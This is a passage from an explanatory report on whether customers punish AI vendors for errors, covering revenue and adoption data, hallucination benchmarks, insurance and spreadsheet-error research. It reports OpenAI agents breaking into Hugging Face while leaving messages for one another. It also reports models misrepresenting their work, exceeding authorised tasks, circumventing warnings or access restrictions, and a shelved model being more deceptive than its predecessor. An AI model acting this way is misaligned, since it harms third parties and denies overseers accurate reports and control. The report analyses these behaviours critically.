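A second round of publicity came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), but according to its own account, its agents had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared software service in May. A security alert led staff to this activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI had therefore failed to act on warnings as well as to control its models, which gave customers a second reason for concern.

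But OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data or its products. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, but the test ran it without the public version's safeguards. Under the earlier account of how users choose, people leave a tool when its errors harm them more than its work helps them. This attack harmed Hugging Face, so developers who used OpenAI's tools the next morning had no loss of their own to weigh. They would leave only out of concern for others or fear that the products might one day do something similar to them.

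Still, the attack is closer to the misalignment that worries safety researchers than are the false reports and broken code developers usually complain about. In a summary of its findings, OpenAI itself describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Ramp's figures show no fall in the number of businesses paying OpenAI. They come from *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) for June, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) for August.

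| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Change | Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | −0.1 | 42.4% | +1.4 |
| July | 39.7% | +0.23 | 43.5% | +1.1 |
| August | 39.8% | +0.09 | 43.8% | +0.34 |

*Share of businesses paying each company, with monthly changes in percentage points. Ramp had updated its method since April, so earlier shares aren't comparable.*

August was the first full month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at another company. OpenAI gained less than Anthropic in all three months, but the difference shrank from 1.5 points in June to 0.25 in August. It is more likely that Anthropic's growth slowed for other reasons than that the break-in helped OpenAI, since Ramp found that AI adoption as a whole was slowing.

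### OpenAI's revenue after the attack

Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue, which often means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at over $40 billion in August and nearly $70 billion in late September. This growth seemed to show even more clearly that the attack had done the company no harm.

Neither figure was calculated on OpenAI's usual basis. In October the company told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The higher September figure came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, says the August figure included the same kind of adjustment. August's $40 billion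 and the corrected $50 billion are therefore different measures and can't be compared directly.

Quarterly revenue is a better guide, although these figures also came from an unnamed person. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If September brought in a twelfth of $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion, then July and August averaged $2.9 billion each, so revenue was rising quickly in the weeks after the disclosure.

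Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter, down from more than 140% in the quarter before, while OpenAI's growth had picked up after a slower period. The comparison again gives no sign that OpenAI lost customers.

But the attack could have cost OpenAI a lot of money. If it reduced the quarter's revenue by 5%, OpenAI would have earned about $10.5 billion without it and grown by 57% instead of 49%. Outsiders couldn't have predicted OpenAI's growth precisely enough to notice the difference. The Straits Times attributes the rise to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, any of which could have outweighed losing some worried customers.

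The quarter may also have ended too soon to show the full effect, because only five weeks remained when the technical reports came out. A company with a yearly contract might wait until it expires to leave, and one that was considering OpenAI for the first time might quietly choose another vendor.

A much larger loss is unlikely. If OpenAI had lost a third of its revenue, its sales would have been on course to more than double in three months without that loss. Anthropic had just grown that fast, so it wasn't impossible, but other evidence also counts against a mass departure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the number of people paying for ChatGPT rose slightly over the quarter, to about 100 million. This is a net figure, so many people could still have left. If nine million cancelled and ten million joined, for example, the total would rise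 by a million.

Growth may since have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) says that annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. It doesn't give a source, so the figures need confirmation. A delayed reaction to the attack could explain them, but so could price cuts. In October OpenAI introduced a model at half the price of two of its others, and customers who switch to a cheaper model can use AI just as much while paying less. A safety failure can also reduce revenue without driving customers away, if it leads a vendor to hold back a new product.

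Cancellation records that include customers' reasons would be much better evidence, but vendors rarely have a motive to publish them. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey may offer an easier test. It ran from June to August and asked developers which companies' models they wanted to use the following year. ITmedia (2026) reports that 49% chose Anthropic and 32% chose OpenAI, although almost equal shares were using each at the time. If Stack Overflow recorded when each person answered, it could check whether interest in OpenAI's models fell after 21 July.

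### Developers who changed tools

Customers switch tools, sometimes quickly. The August 2026 figures from JetBrains show how professional developers' tools at work changed in about half a year.

| Tool | January 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

*Share of professional developers worldwide using each tool at work. Copilot's share was also 29% a year before the later survey.*

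The two columns come from different surveys, so a change of a few points might reflect who answered. That is unlikely to explain the doubling of Claude Code's share. Cursor's share fell most sharply in China, from 28% to 16%. The forum posts that Xue and colleagues studied gave a more favorable impression of Cursor up to late 2025, but users who leave mostly stop posting.

Claude Code and Codex together gained 34 points, while Copilot and Cursor lost 14. So at least 20 points of the growth must have come from people who had been using other tools or none, or who added a second tool without dropping the first. 31% of developers used Claude Code more than any other tool, so most of its users had done more than try it.

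Codex's growth also isn't evidence of how developers reacted to the Hugging Face attack, because JetBrains collected its survey answers between May and July, and OpenAI didn't disclose its role in the attack until 21 July. Part of the growth may have come from publicity, since the share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% to 65%.

### Reliability, capability or price

JetBrains argued in an earlier post, *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), that developers will always move to the tools that give the best results, even if it means leaving a familiar set of products. In January, 91% of Claude Code's users said they were satisfied with it, and it had the highest loyalty scores on the market. But these figures don't show whether users like how much work the tool can do, how rarely it fails or how pleasant it is to use. JetBrains also sells AI tools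 and offers several companies' agents inside its own editors, so it benefits if developers believe in combining tools from different companies.

Reliability is hard to separate from capability, because an agent that can finish a harder task also fails less often on it. Ververs and colleagues credited Claude Opus 4.5 with making coding agents reliable enough for mainstream use, but the model was also more capable.

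Developers probably didn't choose Claude Code mainly for a low rate of false reports, since the SWE-chat sessions, which contained many, came mostly from Claude models. Rival agents may make false reports at least as often. But a coding agent can evidently make them often and still double its market share, as long as developers think it does more for them than the alternatives.

In the Stack Overflow survey, 17% of respondents gave reliability, performance and stability as a reason to recommend a technology, and 16% gave productivity or time savings. Developers evidently care about reliability, but the question covered technology in general, and few developers would describe an AI assistant in the same terms as a database.

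Price affects which model people use more clearly than which company they buy from. Anthropic gained business customers throughout the summer of 2026 while selling the most expensive model on the market, Claude Fable 5. But according to Ramp, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Some companies, facing the same cost pressure that led others to cap their spending, told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default for their staff. They said these models still performed well, so they may have lost little by switching. But a buyer who chooses a weaker model to save money will probably accept some additional errors too.

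Price also contributed to OpenAI's recovery later in the year. Ramp's economist had seen an opening for OpenAI that spring, writing in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Codex "does the same tasks more cheaply" and that switching costs between the models are very low (Kharazian, 2026). If he is right, the earlier example's estimate of ten hours to switch was too high, at least for a developer who only has to choose a different agent. Low switching costs should strengthen market discipline, because customers can leave over a smaller difference in quality. But customers can also leave over a small difference in price, so a vendor that spends more on preventing errors can lose business to one that spends less.

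To isolate the effect of reliability, researchers would need two tools with similar abilities and prices but different error rates, and customers who knew which tool made more errors. Customers rarely know this. Even Ramp, which has spending data from thousands of companies, has no record of how often the work they paid for was wrong.

### Leaving over the Pentagon contract

The clearest recent case of people abandoning an AI product over bad news was a reaction to a Pentagon deal, not to errors. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon, and some people on social media urged others to drop ChatGPT.

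The market research firm Sensor Tower found that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on 28 February at nearly four times the previous day's rate, as Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a day, and Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on that Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but the number was only 2% lower than the week before, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Visits to its website fell more, by 17% from the previous week.

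A large percentage rise in uninstalls can still involve few people. Lee doesn't give the normal rate, but suppose one user in a thousand removes the app on an ordinary day. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level. Over those four days, 12 users in a thousand would have removed the app instead of 4, an additional loss of less than 1% of users. Fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so OpenAI would have lost no subscription revenue from many of those who left.

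The same departures could have been a large gain for Anthropic, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

The protest seems to have faded but not vanished. The website tokenfeed, citing Sensor Tower, says ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Part of both increases must be due to ChatGPT having more users than a year earlier. ChatGPT had also been losing ground before the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that visits to its website fell by about 6% in December 2025, while visits to Google's Gemini rose by 28%. Because of that earlier trend, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the contract's effect.

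Few businesses left OpenAI in the first month. Its share of Ramp's businesses fell by only 0.7 points between January and March, while Anthropic's rose by 11. The dispute may have introduced some firms to Claude, but most of Anthropic's new customers can't have come from firms that stopped paying OpenAI. OpenAI's larger fall in April may have been a delayed reaction, though Anthropic was also winning customers with its coding tools. The Wall Street Journal linked OpenAI's failure to meet several monthly sales targets early in the year to Anthropic's gains in coding and business sales, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

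OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the protest by saying the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also promised to amend the contract so that the Pentagon wouldn't use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Publicity may have mattered more than lost revenue, since a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to care about its reputation even if few customers leave.

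Customers can leave a company over its values more easily than over its errors. Users could object to the contract without checking ChatGPT's answers, and they knew Claude differed in the respect they cared about because Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms. A customer tired of false answers can't be as sure that a rival will give fewer. Users could also protest without having lost anything themselves. If customers had felt as strongly about the break-in at Hugging Face, they could have left OpenAI for the same kind of reason, even though their own data was safe.

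Customer pressure can also work against safeguards. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it considered the company's safeguards too strict.

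## Whether vendors compete on lower error rates

A customer tired of false answers can switch to a more reliable model only if they know which one that is. Vendors could publish their error rates, and any vendor with an unusually low rate would have an obvious reason to advertise it. Several do publish figures, and on some tests their models make far fewer false statements than they did in 2025. But vendors mostly compare a new model with their own older ones, on tests they designed, so the figures are little help to someone choosing between companies.

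### What vendors report

OpenAI has repeatedly claimed lower hallucination rates when launching new models. The claims below come from Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) and The Next Web (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's result | Earlier model |
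|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.6% of claims incorrect | 12.9% for GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% of responses with a major error | 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hallucination rate of 4.2% | 12.2% |

These figures come from more than one test, so they don't establish a steady decline. Aigazine also reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, less than an eighth of the rate in the first row, presumably because the prompts and settings differed. GPT-5.1 Thinking also made major errors more often than the earlier GPT-5 Thinking, in 8.8% of responses compared with 7.3%.

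OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety. Hallucination isn't one of them and is covered in a short section later on. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these conversations are unusually error-prone, OpenAI warns against treating the results as everyday rates, so customers still can't tell from the card how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

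The card gives more space to false success reports. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into misrepresenting their work, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. In simulations of OpenAI staff's coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Developers complain about failures like these, so OpenAI is at least measuring problems its customers care about.

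OpenAI's advertising for GPT-6 Astra concentrates on what the model can do. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as the smartest and best-aligned model in the world, then lists near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics, abstract puzzles and hacking. The announcement's opening gives no error rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work.

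Anthropic seems to report more about honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide by hugobowne, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for false facts, hallucinations about the model's input, and resistance to false premises. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot that Anthropic's include. But Anthropic's main result, like OpenAI's, is that its new model beat its own earlier models, in this case on nearly every measure. Google has its own factuality benchmark, and Google's model came first on it, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

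Capability claims are easier to compare than claims about error rates, because outside organisations run tests such as ARC-AGI-3 on many companies' models. A vendor can't easily hide falling behind on those tests, but if it does badly on an internal hallucination test, it can report a different one.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argued in 2025 that whoever built a chatbot that didn't make things up would win an enormous market, yet three years of work had reduced the problem only moderately. One explanation, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that the industry's own tests encourage guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

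A language model first learns to imitate a large collection of text. It can learn to spell this way because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that imitating the text would produce some false statements even if all of it were true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to invent an answer to at least 20% of birthday questions.

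Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers this way. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

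Suppose two models each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong | 40 | 7 |
| Declined | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Score after losing a point per wrong answer | 20 | 51 |

A ranks first on accuracy, although B gives 33 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 6% as much harm as a right answer does good.

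The earlier example of a 60-minute task shows what this difference could be worth to a customer. We assume that when the model declines, the user does the task by hand and skips the 15-minute check.

| User | By hand | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm and checks the output | 60 | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| Bears a tenth of the harm and doesn't check | 60 | 34 | 35.2 |

*Expected cost to the user, in minutes per task.*

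A user who bears all the harm from wrong answers should avoid tool A but would save 11 minutes per task with tool B. A user who bears a tenth of the harm slightly prefers A, because that user loses 60 minutes whether a tool answers wrongly or refuses to answer, and A is right a little more often. Customers who pass most of the harm on to others therefore give vendors no reason to build B.

OpenAI has sold models that differ in much the same way. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, according to *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's blog post about the paper. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest, so it looks slightly worse if judged by accuracy alone.

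Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess that is 75% likely to be right averages zero, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher. They want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this scoring because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the others.

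Training experiments partly support the diagnosis. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding models only for right answers improved their accuracy but stopped them from ever declining to answer. Penalising wrong answers often led models to decline everything, because declining is the safest choice early in training, when a model gets most questions wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with moderate rewards for "I don't know", which significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. So vendors can probably build something like model B, though it takes some care.

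Better grading wouldn't remove every error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers aren't guesses, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. If a model has learned a popular myth as fact, uncertainty wouldn't lead it to decline to answer.

### Error rates on independent tests

At least one prominent independent test now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them on 6,000 difficult questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

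When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, even though Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis launched a new version in October 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on it. The new version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

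The two leading companies' results closely resemble those of models A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon ranks first on the published score despite its lower accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* reports that GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% in April 2026, along with the highest accuracy at the time, 57%. This means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The rate can also make a weak model look good. In June, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1% (Artificial Analysis). It must have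 declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

Anthropic and Google have also swapped strengths. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's early lead to a low hallucination rate, while Gemini 3 Pro's high score came mainly from accuracy. A year later, Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates and Anthropic had the most accurate model. If vendors were all competing to reduce wrong answers, we might expect them to move in the same direction.

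A second well-known measure shows less sign of progress. Since 2023, the software company Vectara has run a leaderboard of hallucination rates, which tests whether models stick to a given text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) finds that models still frequently add unsupported claims. Vectara has since switched to a harder set of texts, so older rates aren't comparable. On the new set in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 12.0%, while Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 9.8% (CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*). Vectara uses software to detect unsupported claims, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that current detectors have much room for improvement.

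The evidence therefore suggests that models give far fewer wrong answers to factual questions than they used to, at least when their instructions encourage them to decline to answer. Customers rarely write such instructions. It's less clear that models now summarise documents more faithfully. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o.

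Either Kalai and colleagues' request is slowly having an effect, or others have reached the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main ranking of models, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It also built a legal test with Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers. The test gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the rest is perfect. A vendor that wants to top these rankings has a reason to reduce false statements even if its customers never complain about them.

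### Price, indemnities and insurance

Buyers could also punish errors when they compare prices. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechRepublic that buyers should compare models by "the price per task" instead of the price per token. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $1 and succeeds 95% of the time. If each attempt also takes $15 of a person's time to check, a finished task costs about $31 with the cheap model and $17 with the expensive one. This comparison favors the more reliable model only if the checks catch failures. If nobody notices the cheap model's failures, they count as finished tasks, and the cheap model appears to cost less per task.

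A vendor's promise to cover customers' losses from wrong answers, called an indemnity, would be more convincing than a benchmark score because a vendor that exaggerated its model's reliability would have to pay for the resulting losses. If the contract disclaims accuracy, the customer bears them. Magesh and colleagues' test of legal tools shows why a customer might want more than the vendor's claims about accuracy.

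Insurers have begun leaving more of the loss with customers too. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three optional exclusions from ISO, which drafts standard policies for American insurers. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI wide enough to include any model that produces text, images or code. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and fiduciaries. It applies even when a customer fails to recognise that someone else's material came from AI. The law firm Fenwick says insurers more often exclude AI risks than explicitly agree to cover them.

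An insurance exclusion could strengthen market discipline by making customers bear more of the harm. In the example above, a firm whose insurer paid nine-tenths of the damage would use model A without checking. Without the insurance, it would be better off using model B and checking carefully.

But a blanket exclusion treats both models alike, so a customer gets no discount for choosing the safer one. An insurer that charged less to cover model B would give customers and vendors a much clearer signal. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may decide to price the risk instead of excluding it, partly because broad exclusions make their policies harder to sell. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Insurers also face risks other than wrong answers. Patent and copyright claims were among the most common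 AI lawsuits in a study by the broker Gallagher.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

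Customers had complained about similar faults in earlier agents, which disobeyed instructions and misreported their work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, listed the way the model "communicates back to the user" among its failings, so OpenAI may have expected customers to dislike it. But customers had never used the model, and OpenAI's revenue had grown quickly over the summer despite the attack on Hugging Face. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason to release it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day news of the shelving broke, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

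Customer demand may have contributed to the problem. Asianet Newsable reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness". OpenAI said the previous model's misaligned behaviour in coding generally came from overeagerness to finish a task and from reading instructions too permissively. Customers who complain that an agent gives up too soon are asking for a more persistent one, which may be more likely to exceed its instructions.

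OpenAI had more immediate reasons to fear governments and courts. Fifteen state attorneys general had ordered it to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Florida's attorney general had sued the company and was asking a court to require outside checks on its new models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at Australia's public health insurance system. If OpenAI had released a model that its own tests had found deceptive, and the model had caused harm, those test results would have helped anyone suing the company. Liability is therefore a plausible motive, though neither Jain nor the press reports mention a law or court order that forced the decision.

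Jain said the model missed OpenAI's internal standard, which is particularly high for models it releases to users. This is the most direct evidence of the cause, but it comes from the company and doesn't explain why OpenAI set the standard where it did.

OpenAI's standard for releasing models had probably risen. Customers could already buy GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one of OpenAI's later tests, Sol tried to get around warnings or access restrictions in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran that test without its usual safeguards, and built it too late to use in deciding whether to sell Sol. The press reports compare GPT-6.1 Astra only with its predecessor, so it may still have behaved better than Sol. If it did, OpenAI withheld a better-behaved model than one it had sold a few months earlier. In between, OpenAI's own agents carried out a serious attack and legal pressure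 mounted, but the company had no visible loss of customers. OpenAI tightened its internal policy after the attack and had legal reasons to enforce it, so that policy is a more likely cause of the higher standard than customer demand.

With this decision, OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by scrapping a product. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it plans to reuse the cancelled model's base for later versions, with further training to reward the right behaviour. We would learn more about its priorities if it had to choose between releasing a flawed model and having nothing competitive to sell, with no attorney general scrutinizing it.

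## Spreadsheets, Wikipedia and other error-prone tools in wide use

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. A vendor may act much more slowly when the flaw is in a product that people already own and are used to. AI assistants are too new to show how slowly, but some flaws in older tools have long, well-documented histories. In 2004, researchers reported that Microsoft's spreadsheet program, Excel, was turning gene names into dates. Microsoft did not make an option to turn this off broadly available until 2023.

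### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Most spreadsheet errors come from the person building the spreadsheet. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects detailed inspections of 85 spreadsheets in use at organisations. The inspectors, mostly commercial auditors, found errors in 94% of them. Small error rates add up quickly because each result depends on many cells. If each cell has a 1% chance of being wrong, a total that depends on 100 cells has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong cell.

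Researchers disagree about how often spreadsheet cells contain errors. In *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) criticised an earlier version of Panko's compilation because 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind its cell error rate came from one study. That study counted "issues" that auditors raised about first drafts, which the developers then revised an average of six times.

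| Source of the estimate | Sample | Cells with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Panko's compilation of laboratory studies | 967 people | 3.9% |
| Panko's earlier compilation of audits | 43 spreadsheets | 5.2% |
| The same audits without the disputed study | 13 spreadsheets | 1.3% |
| Powell and colleagues' own audit | 50 spreadsheets | 0.9% to 1.8% |

*The audits counted only cells with formulas.*

The 94% figure is less sensitive to this dispute. Without the disputed study, it falls only to 91%.

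Many of these errors do no harm. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), the same team reviewed 25 spreadsheets with the people who had built them. Nine had no errors. The other 16 contained 117 errors, 47 of which did not affect any result. The largest error changed a figure by more than $100 million. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and American accounting law, reports that two leading spreadsheet auditors independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper".

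Many of the spreadsheets' developers weren't surprised to hear about the errors. Some said that the result was "close enough" or that nobody used it any more. Developers who put up with a coding agent's mistakes have a similar attitude, which is sensible if people take more care when more is at stake. Powell and colleagues saw no sign that they did. One of the best spreadsheets in the sample scheduled staff at a medical practice, where someone would almost certainly have caught a mistake, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were error-prone and hard to understand.

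Spreadsheet users tend to be overconfident, whereas many AI users say they distrust their tools. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment in which participants built a spreadsheet and estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of participants had made one. When the researchers later asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

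Checking a spreadsheet catches fewer errors than people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors. According to Panko, people overestimate checking because they remember the errors they fix but don't know how many remain. The same problem affects anyone who judges an AI tool by the mistakes they have caught.

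Knowing the figures doesn't necessarily change what companies do. A blog post also called *Spreadsheet Errors* quotes Panko on a corporate officer who accepted the error rates but thought inspecting every cell was impractical. Panko took the officer to mean that the company should go on basing critical decisions on bad numbers. The officer may have had a point, since an inspection can take several days per spreadsheet and many errors are harmless. But a company that doesn't inspect its spreadsheets can't tell which ones contain harmful errors.

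### Thirty years of the same mistakes

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Faulty formulas, mistyped data and mistakes in moving data caused 71 of them and occurred throughout those years. In 1995 someone at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign, and one of its funds had to withdraw a promised dividend. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund said a mistyped date had cost it about $92 million. The collection shows that such mistakes persist, but not whether they have become rarer per spreadsheet, because it consists mostly of serious failures that reached the press.

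Official warnings haven't ended spreadsheet errors. In November 2023 Britain's data protection regulator told public authorities to stop answering information requests with original spreadsheets, because these can contain hidden personal data. South Gloucestershire Council later published a spreadsheet whose hidden worksheets exposed the details of 625 people who had commented on a planning application. In the most serious case of this kind, a Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. In both cases, the people put at risk had never used the spreadsheet.

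The best-known spreadsheet error affected a debate about economic policy. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Governments cited the paper to justify austerity, while other researchers tried and failed to reproduce its results. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), the graduate student Thomas Herndon asked the two economists for their spreadsheet and received it in early April 2013. He and two of his professors released their critique on 16 April. The error had lasted three years, but outsiders exposed it within weeks once they could read the formulas.

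One formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet should have averaged rows 30 to 49 but stopped at row 44, which left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff thanked the critics and corrected the mistake in *Errata* (2013). The slip mattered less than its fame suggests. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, calculated average growth of 2.2% a year in the high-debt group, compared with −0.1% in the original paper. According to a passage of the critique quoted in AlterNet's *Meet 28 year old student who exposed two Harvard professors* (2014), the spreadsheet slip accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the error. The critics blamed the rest on excluded data and the way Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted their averages. Rogoff (2013) admitted the coding error but accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission.

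The argument was about the economists' work, and Microsoft bore little responsibility because Excel had correctly averaged the rows they selected. The gene names are a better test of pressure on a vendor, since Excel itself changed what people had entered.

### Gene names that turned into dates

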